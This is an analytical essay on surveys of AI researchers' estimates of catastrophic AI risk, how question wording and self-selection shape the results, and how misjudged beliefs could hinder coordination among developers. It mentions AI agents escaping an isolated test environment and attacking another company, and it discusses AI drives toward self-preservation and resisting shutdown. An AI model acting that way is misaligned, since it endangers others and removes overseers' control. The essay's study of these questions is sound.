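# Who believes advanced AI poses catastrophic risk, and why it matters for coordination among developers

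## Beliefs about AI risk and beliefs about other people's beliefs

Since at least 2016, researchers have surveyed people who work on artificial intelligence about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and others have asked the general public similar questions. The answers bear on whether companies competing to build the most capable AI systems could slow down together or adopt the same safeguards. That depends partly on how dangerous their leaders think the technology is, and partly on what those leaders think of one another.

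Take two frontier developers, that is, companies that train the most capable general AI models. The head of each company privately thinks that the next model carries a real chance of disaster, and each would gladly delay it if the other company delayed as well. Neither has told the other. Each has watched the other give confident interviews and announce release dates, and has concluded that the other is not worried and would laugh at the suggestion. So nobody makes the suggestion, and both companies press on. The two may be right about the danger or they may be exaggerating it. Either way each is mistaken about the other, and one frank conversation would show it. (Whether the conversation would also change what they do is a harder question, since a worried company can still gain by going ahead alone.)

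### What a catastrophe from AI means

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the chance that AI causes human extinction. Much of the discussion concerns deliberate misuse and loss of control. In deliberate misuse, a person uses an AI system to help with an attack, for example by having it explain how to make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

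According to that account, a loss of control would require three things: systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a setting that gives them the necessary access. Training might create that propensity by leaving a system with goals its developers never intended, which the field calls misalignment. A person might also create it by instructing the system to escape its controls, so misuse and loss of control can overlap.

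Experts disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. The evidence it reviewed, all published before December 2025, was too thin to determine whether the abilities and tendencies of existing systems would develop enough to cause a loss of control. The evidence on misuse is also incomplete. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, but it remains hard to tell how much the practical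 difficulties of making such weapons still hinder attackers.

No survey can fill these gaps, because collecting more opinions does not supply decisive evidence if the people surveyed lack it. Waiting is also of limited help. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If the century passes without one, both will have seen what they expected. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the 0.1% estimate, but it would come too late to be useful.

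Surveys can show what AI researchers believe, even if the researchers' forecasts are poor. AI Impacts, a research organisation that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, gives an example in the *FAQ* defending its methods. People have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential catastrophe, and a survey can show that this assumption is false.

### Misjudging the risk and misjudging other people

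The word "misperception" covers two different mistakes. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and thinks a tenth of her colleagues are worried about one. She misperceives the risk if the true chance is much higher, and she misperceives her colleagues' beliefs if half of them are worried. Anyone can find the second mistake by asking her colleagues, but nobody can show her the true chance of a catastrophe.

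In *Misperceptions About Others*, the economists Bursztyn and Yang (2022) reviewed 81 papers that asked people to guess what others think, do or are like. They could score a guess only where somebody had measured the truth. For guesses about a group's opinions, they used the opinions its members reported, and counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of that figure. By this test, misperceptions were common on almost every kind of topic. The same method can't score beliefs about the size of AI risk itself, because there is no measured figure to compare them with.

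Claims such as "the public misperceives AI risk" are often based on a gap between the public's answers and experts' answers. The gap is real, but calling it an error by the public assumes that the experts are right.

Checking a belief about other people's views against a survey is only as reliable as the survey. If an engineer's colleagues play down their worries when a stranger asks, or if the worried ones are more willing to reply, her guess about their views may be closer to the truth than the survey result. The wording also has to match, because a guess about how many colleagues are "worried" can't be checked against a count of those who gave a probability of catastrophe above 5%.

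### A late instructor

An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) helps define the remaining terms. A class is waiting for its instructor, Peter, who phoned each student separately earlier that day to say he would be late.

Each student now has a first-order belief, meaning a belief about the world, that Peter will be late. Each may also have second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. For example, Anna, one of the students, may have a belief about whether her classmate Ben expects Peter to be on time. Peter's lateness is mutual knowledge because every student knows about it. Mutual knowledge doesn't depend on second-order beliefs, so this would still be true if every student thought she was the only one who got a call.

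If they do all suppose that, the class shows pluralistic ignorance, which means that most members of a group misjudge what most of the group thinks. The social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the idea a century ago. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research since then, stresses that members of such a group are confidently mistaken about what the group thinks, not merely unsure. If Anna only wonders whether the others have heard, she has made no mistake. It also isn't enough for Anna alone to be wrong, because the members' errors have to be in the same direction.

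Now Ben says aloud, "Peter told me he'll be late." Nobody learns anything new about Peter, but the fact is now common knowledge, which means that every student knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that she knows it, and so on without end.

The endless levels affect what people do. Suppose Anna and Ben would each rather wait in the café, but only if the other comes too, and they cannot talk beforehand. After the private calls, Anna expects Ben to go to the classroom, so she goes there herself. Now suppose she overhears Peter's call to Ben, but Ben does not know that she did or that Peter called her too. She then knows that Ben knows, but she still has reason to go to the classroom, because Ben will expect to find her there and go there himself. If Ben learns about her call, that removes the doubt at one level, but Anna may not know that he has learned of it,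 so the same doubt returns one level up. Ben's remark removes the doubts at every level at once, because each student hears it and sees the others hear it. The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of reasoning in 1960 with a couple who lose each other in a department store, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of social conventions on it in 1969.

People rarely reason through more than a few levels of beliefs about other people's beliefs, so philosophers have worked out weaker notions than common knowledge, such as common belief. The size of the risk from AI cannot be common knowledge, because nobody knows it. A fact about people could become common knowledge, for instance that the heads of most frontier developers are worried. But publishing a survey may not be enough to make it so, because many people may read the survey without knowing who else has.

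Pluralistic ignorance can last a long time because people misread each other's behaviour. In the classroom studies that *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes, confused students keep their hands down for fear of asking something stupid. Each sees the other hands stay down and concludes that everyone else has understood. A 1931 study found the same pattern in American college fraternities. Most white members said privately that they had no objection to admitting students from racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out, and those in favour believed they were in the minority.

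People also tend to assume that others are more like themselves than they are, which is called the false consensus effect. This effect pushes worried people to overestimate how common worry is, but it can coexist with pluralistic ignorance. For example, if 60% of a group is worried, the worried members might guess 40% on average and the unworried members 20%. The worried members guess higher, as false consensus predicts, but both groups' average guesses are still too low.

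### Reading the surveys

Surveys that ask for a probability usually collect many small answers and a few very large ones. Here is an invented set of nine answers to the question of how likely an AI catastrophe is:

0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80%

The median, the answer in the middle, is 5%. The mean is 19%, because the answers of 50% and 80% pull it up. If the most worried person's answer rose from 80% to 99%, the mean would rise to about 21% and the median would not change. A headline that gives only one of these figures doesn't show that five of the nine people said 5% or less and four said 10% or more. The most common answer can differ from both the median and the mean. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was around 1% and the median was around 15%.

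A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who take part, so it depends on what counts as taking part. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a response rate of 7.6% for their 2024 survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, while AI Impacts gives 4% for the same survey. Both figures are defensible. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the questionnaire, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis. AI Impacts reports a 15% response rate for its own 2023 survey, counting everyone who answered any question; 14% reached the last question.

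A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, a problem called self-selection. Imagine 1,000 researchers of whom 100 are worried. If 30% of the worried ones reply and 10% of the others do, the survey collects 30 worried answers and 90 unworried ones, so 25% of respondents are worried when the true share is 10%. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and by sending an invitation that does not mention risk. It also found that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median answer on extinction or a similar outcome as respondents overall. This is good evidence against the suspicion that activists produced the result, although AI Impacts is defending its own work. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that dismissive researchers stayed away. Of the twelve people who explained in 2024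 why they had declined, two mentioned the consequences they expected such research to have.

Survey results also depend on whether the question mentions catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk. Someone who would put the chance of extinction at 5% if asked could easily have answered "misinformation", so a low figure on the open question does not contradict a higher one on a probability question. Rethink Priorities has noted that open questions tend to capture the threats people think of first, and that they keep respondents from picking a danger they had never heard of off a list. The results also depend heavily on how the answers are sorted. O'Donovan and colleagues used separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control (4%), and malicious use (about 11%), and the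 answer of a researcher who fears an engineered pandemic might have been put in any of several categories.

"Is it possible?", "How likely is it?" and "Are you concerned?" are different questions. One person can consistently answer "yes", "about 1%" and "very", because a 1% chance of everybody dying is reason enough to be very concerned. Another can think a catastrophe fairly likely but feel little concern because she expects it long after her death. So Gizmodo's report that more than 80% of AI researchers expressed "extreme" or "substantial" concern about misinformation is not comparable to a median probability of extinction.

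The most criticized questions are those about likelihood, such as a person's own probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, informally called p(doom). O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and divided the field is. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part in AI Impacts' survey and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

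There is also some doubt about what people mean by the numbers they give. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those people gave to the ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who means one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right about rounding, but it does not show that people have a settled estimate, and AI Impacts grants that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across wordings. It also grants that answers to its main question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", do not show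 which researchers had extinction in mind.

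## What AI researchers say, and how the question changes the answer

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times, most recently in December 2024. In that survey, half of respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. In the same year, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed a larger group and reported that very few AI researchers worry about an existential threat. The two results conflict much less than they seem to, because the teams asked different questions.

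### Four waves of one survey

The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents. They were asked to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will one day exist. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%.

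AI Impacts repeated the question in the summer of 2022 among researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, a response rate of about 17%. The median answer was again 5% and the mean was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a chance of at least 10%. Random subsets of respondents also got a more direct question. One subset estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a comparably severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. Another estimated the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leading to the same result.

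In October 2023 AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six, wrote to around 20,000 researchers and heard from 2,778, or 15%. It added a third version of the direct question, limited to "the next 100 years". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), give these results for the 2023 wave:

| What the question was about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
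|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out "extremely bad", assuming that it exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Each respondent got the HLMI question and one of the other three, chosen at random, so the spread from 38% to 51% comes mostly from the wording rather than from who answered each question.

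The HLMI question produced the lowest figure even though respondents were told to assume that such machines will exist. They had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered the probability they gave to the worst one. The direct questions also covered disempowerment, which some people may not have counted as "extremely bad".

The answers to the control question are harder to defend. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so a consistent person can't give it a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% in the group that saw the control question and 5% in the group that saw the general question. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to picture when the question names a cause.

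The medians make this difference look bigger than it was. On the general question, the median was 5% and 47% of respondents said 10% or more, so at most about 3% gave an answer in between. With so few answers in that range, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents say 10% or more. On the control question, 51% did. With groups of this size, the gap of four percentage points between 47% and 51% could be chance.

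AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the newest wave, released in September 2026. The notice calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since the 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, giving a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18%. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, a smaller share than in 2022 or 2023.

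The median has doubled since 2023, from 5% to 10%, while the mean on the general question was already about 16% that year. The median could double if only about four in every hundred respondents moved from 5% to 10%. Researchers may well have become more worried, but these figures are weak evidence of a large change, especially because the response rate was lower.

The spread of answers is more informative than either average. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by Hanania, cites a December 2024 survey, evidently the same one, in which a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that outsiders have no expert consensus to defer to.

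December 2024 is also a long time ago in this field. Those answers predate July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet only about 10% expected AI's long-term effect to be extremely negative, and nearly half expected it to be good. With 103 respondents, sampling error alone could shift a figure like that last one by ten percentage points. The pattern is familiar all the same, because "plausible" is a much lower bar than "expected". (In 2022, 36% of researchers in language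 processing had agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.)

### Worry, optimism and speed

A researcher who gives catastrophe a 5% or 10% chance can still be an optimist. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

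Such a researcher may not want AI progress to slow down either. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so slowing down would not mean falling behind a rival. Even then, only 35% preferred slower progress, and nearly all of those chose "somewhat slower" over "much slower". Another 27% chose the current speed, and 39% wanted faster progress.

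This result bears directly on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI systems. In the same survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so a good number of them must have been content with the current speed or wanted it to be faster. Someone can reasonably see a serious risk and still not want a slowdown, for example because she expects faster development to cure diseases sooner, or doubts that a delay would make AI safer. So counting the people who see a serious risk overestimates how many would join a slowdown if everyone else did. Almost 40% of the Cybernews respondents said that development of the most advanced systems should slow down, which is close to the 2023 figure, although the questions differ too much for a real comparison.

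Support for safety research is much broader. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should prioritise research on reducing AI's risks more than it does, up from 49% in 2016.

### One worry or one number

In the UCL survey, 3,718 of the more than 4,000 researchers answered the open question about the one thing that worried them most. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the team first tried automated methods to sort the answers into categories, but ended up doing it by hand, with Karanam as the main coder. The team put 3.4% of the answers, from about 126 people, in the existential risk category.

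No other worry dominated either. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, ahead of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", is the answer to the question in the title.

The same people could produce both this result and the AI Impacts result. Suppose a researcher thinks that fake videos will almost certainly damage elections, that AI will probably destroy many jobs, and that there is a 10% chance of it ending in extinction. AI Impacts asks her specifically about extinction, so she answers 10% and joins the 47% who gave at least that much on the general question. The UCL team gives her an empty box with room for one worry, and she has to decide what "most worries" means. If she goes by likelihood, she writes about fake videos. She might instead write about jobs because her brother has just lost his. She writes about extinction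 only if she goes by how bad the outcome would be, perhaps multiplied by its probability.

The result also depends on how coders classify the answers. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable and independent. AI Impacts' direct question included disempowerment if it was severe and permanent, but the UCL team had a separate category for disempowerment (1.0%) and another for advanced AI in general (2.0%).

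The same 100 researchers could produce both survey results without contradicting themselves. In the AI Impacts survey, 47 of them might put the risk at 10% or more. If about three of those 47 named extinction as their greatest worry, the UCL survey would find about 3%.

AI Impacts' own data contain something close to this experiment. In 2023 it also asked about half of its respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" ranked seventh by the share expressing extreme concern. These respondents came from the same sample that gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. If AI Impacts had let each of them name only one worry, few would probably have chosen the misaligned system.

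Karanam is therefore right that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. But saying they are not concerned about it goes too far, because a researcher whose second-greatest fear is extinction is counted the same as one who finds the idea silly.

The shares in Karanam's full table add up to about 137%, so many answers must have received more than one label. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment together account for at most 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use alone. Karanam also groups categories and finds that nearly a quarter of the answers concern how people use or misuse AI. This group is larger than the one about advanced AI and loss of control under any reasonable grouping. Some respondents mentioned rogue superintelligence only to say that it did not worry them, and 5.1% named hype about AI as a main worry.

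Readers can make too much of AI Impacts' numbers. A median of 5% or 10% shows what researchers say about extinction when asked. It doesn't show that they think about it often or that it affects what they work on.

Reports can also misstate the question that experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects predictions from experts and from people with good forecasting records, asked its expert panel to guess how the panel itself would judge AI progress by 2030. On average, the experts expected 23% of panellists to say that a "rapid" scenario fitted best. FRI first published this as though the experts had given rapid progress a 23% chance. A comment on *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records that FRI corrected the wording after a critic objected.

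### Dietterich's objection

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answers to such questions could support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering.

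The complaint about the assumption is accurate for the HLMI question, but it doesn't explain the results, because the three direct questions don't make that assumption and produced higher figures. His broader point, that a questionnaire about extinction suggests extinction, is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts answers part of it, since half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. Still, the UCL result suggests few of them would have brought up extinction unprompted.

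Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That doesn't really contradict Dietterich, who wants funding for detailed studies of each risk and benefit to determine how large the risk is.

Some critics suspect that funding influenced the questions, because AI Impacts has received money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please anyone because money for this work has been easy to find. Readers can't check that claim, but AI Impacts publishes the questions for them to read.

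### The researchers who did not reply

Dietterich is also an example of self-selection, since he chose not to take part because of his opinions. Among the researchers who replied in 2023, 47% gave at least 10% on the general question. If the 85% who didn't take part would all have answered 0%, that share would fall to 7%, and if they would all have answered 10% or more, it would rise to 92%. Neither extreme is plausible, and where the true share lies between them depends on how strongly worry affects the decision to reply.

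If researchers who see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something like it were three times as likely to reply as the others, the 47% share among respondents would correspond to about 23% of everyone AI Impacts invited. About 31% of the worried researchers and 10% of the rest would have taken part. The survey would then have greatly overestimated how common this level of worry is, but nearly one in four researchers would still share it.

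A threefold difference seems unlikely given what AI Impacts knows about how people decided whether to respond. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see only the first three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Anyone who declined because questions about AI catastrophe irritated them must therefore mostly have known or guessed beforehand that the survey would ask them. AI Impacts also tried different logos and affiliations in the 2022 invitations and saw no systematic effect on replies, though it admits this was not a careful experiment.

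Some groups replied less often than others. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation lowers the figures. These gaps are far smaller than threefold. But while AI Impacts could look up where people had studied, it could not look up the opinions of those who never answered.

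Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, also ignored the invitation, because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that the survey attracted junior researchers who get less email. Among those who replied, senior and junior researchers gave similar probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. Mitchell also criticized the survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts can't answer that criticism by raising the response rate, because it concerns who counts as an AI researcher.

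The best outside check on AI Impacts' results is a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a very similar question about HLMI. Of those contacted, 20% took part, and their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported a median of 5% and acknowledged the difference. AI Impacts could be attracting somewhat more worried people, or the medians might differ only because many respondents choose small round numbers such as 2% and 5%. Either way, the typical researcher in those years probably put the risk in the low single digits or slightly above, while a sizeable minority gave far higher numbers.

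### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts about the beliefs behind their risk estimates, to try to explain why people who know the same technology give answers from 0% to nearly 100%. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students, some personal contacts and the AI safety researchers on a fellowship in Cambridge. About 10% replied. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

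Respondents who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposite view, "uncontrollable agent", holds that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

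People who agree on every fact about present AI systems can still disagree about the risk, because they disagree about whether future AI will remain a tool or have goals. Those who expect a tool worry about accidents and misuse, but not about an AI that works against people, and they think an off switch would deal with most accidents. If an AI has goals, however, it might not let anyone reach the switch.

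Field's clusters are patterns in the answers, but they don't divide the respondents neatly into two camps. In his abstract, Field reports that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (his table has 77%). Yet 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both items, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. They may have thought that the danger deserves attention and that others exaggerate it, which is a sensible position. The 78% also can't be used as an estimate of the risk, because "should be concerned" is a judgement about professional duty.

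The safety researchers in the sample answered differently from academics and people in industry, who differed little from each other on most statements. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.3 on whether humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while academics averaged 2.9. Safety researchers also thought it much more likely that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence (3.6 against 2.4). Their averages probably rest on only seven people, because all nine work out as multiples of one-seventh.

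### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

Field argues that researchers disagree partly because sceptics are unfamiliar with AI safety. One concept he tested was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, a system that manages a warehouse and one that proves theorems would both fail at their tasks if switched off, and both could do more with extra computing power. Each therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

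According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his table contradicts this. It puts 63% in the two lowest categories, "never heard of it" and "heard of it". The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least that share had heard of it. Even so, unfamiliarity was common, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

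Researchers can know an argument without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but fewer respondents knew that term. Specialists are also often unfamiliar with each other's vocabulary. For example, 43% of the experts had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning.

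The link between familiarity and concern could arise because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people read the arguments. In a sample this small, much of the link could also come from a handful of safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and chose that work because they were worried. A single round of questions about beliefs and vocabulary can't separate these explanations.

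The much larger AI Impacts survey is evidence against ignorance as the main cause of scepticism. If ignorance were the main cause, respondents who had thought little about the problem should have been far less worried than the rest, but their median answer was no lower. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. People can think about the effects of very advanced machines without reading the safety literature, though, so Field could still be right about a smaller effect.

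AI Impacts also asked its respondents about an argument from Stuart Russell, author of a leading AI textbook, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". After reading a summary of the argument, 54% in 2023 called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, so respondents still disagreed about it after reading the same summary. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on this problem now than on other problems in AI.

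AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely it is that some leading AI systems in 2043 will have each of eleven traits. The median estimate was below 50% only for taking actions to attain power, which indicates that this is where many of them stop accepting the argument for catastrophic risk.

Some sceptics plainly know the arguments they reject. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She objects that predictions of extinction are not falsifiable, meaning no observation could prove them wrong. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one part of the story, that an AI system could design and release a deadly virus. He says the order of the steps, the temperature and the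 surroundings all have to be right, and that if designing such things were easy, designing drugs would be too. Two people can't show how common informed scepticism is, but more reading on AI safety seems unlikely to change either of their minds.

People who know the technology well also disagree. In interviews with 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies.

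In a 2022 FRI study, Karger and colleagues asked groups with different kinds of expertise for the probability that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues cite the medians, which were 0.38% for superforecasters (generalists with excellent records of prediction), 3% for AI experts, and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk. Field's explanation would predict this order, because the people who presumably knew the arguments best were the most worried. But the existential risk experts' median was close to that of the AI experts, and the two groups' margins of error overlap widely. The study included only 15 existential risk experts, so the comparison is rough. People who know the arguments better seem to give somewhat higher estimates, but this leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

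Many researchers attribute the disagreement to the other side's ignorance. In 2023, 55% of the respondents whom AI Impacts asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field, by contrast, suspects that sceptics haven't learned about AI safety. Anyone who expects the other side to change its mind once it is better informed has less reason to look for an arrangement that both could accept now.

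### Asking the people most worried

Estimates are much higher among people who work on AI risk. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine said 70% or more.

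The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in 2023. The summit's median was 25%, and only the most worried quarter of researchers gave an answer that high in December 2024. The questions were worded slightly differently, and the summit's didn't mention AI as the cause, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

Selection explains a good deal more. People who consider an existential catastrophe likely are more willing to build a career around preventing one. The summit drew on the leaders among them, and one attendee complained that the guests came disproportionately from a single circle of like-minded organisations. Some had read essays by other attendees before they answered. The figures also exclude those who declined to share their answers publicly. An average from such a group shows what the leaders of one community think, but it is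 almost no evidence of the views of AI researchers in general.

Even within this group, people meant different things. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility but might not be bad. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences had a major influence on the future. A headline about a 25% chance of extinction would misreport both views.

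Calling respondents "experts" can hide this kind of selection. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, nearly all of whom qualified by having worked on AI risk for at least two years. That criterion suits a study that needs informed judgements about which risks to tackle first, but the respondents don't represent people who build AI, since only nine worked at a frontier AI company.

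Audiences can also be self-selected, since people who choose to attend an event about extinction are likely to be worried already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard University event, who answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' general one before the discussion began. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and their mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the event took place more than two years later, and the organisers changed the wording slightly and offered ranges to choose from.

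None of this makes the worried groups wrong, and AI researchers aren't neutral either. Someone who concludes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to spend her career making it more capable, so the people who stay in the field may be less worried than those who considered joining it.

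## What people inside AI companies believe

Employees at a handful of companies would have to carry out a slowdown, and there is little evidence about what they think. Nobody appears to have published a representative, independent survey of frontier developers' staff on catastrophic risk. An outsider would struggle to draw a random sample because only the companies have complete lists of their employees.

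AIWI, a nonprofit that works for employee protections in AI, has opened an anonymous questionnaire to anyone at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It includes a few trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. The rest are about the concerns employees could raise, the barriers to speaking up and the channels for complaints, not the likelihood of a catastrophe. AIWI plans to publish a report, but it will probably over-represent employees with a grievance, because respondents choose whether to take part.

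That leaves interviews, press reports, employees' own posts, and an older survey that mixed company staff with outsiders.

### Twenty-five interviews

In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, which the team defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three came from other companies and two from nonprofits. Each spoke anonymously for 40 to 60 minutes.

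The team asked about the danger that AI systems may soon help significantly to build better AI systems, which could then help even more with the next ones. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, this loop keeps accelerating and eventually needs no human help.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger worse, because faster AI research would speed up whatever AI can be used for. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in six. But the team did not ask participants how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and someone can rank one AI risk above all the others while still thinking they are all small.

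Participants in sixteen interviews expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least eleven people must have both expressed such doubts and named automation among the top risks. The most common doubt was whether there would be enough computing power. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

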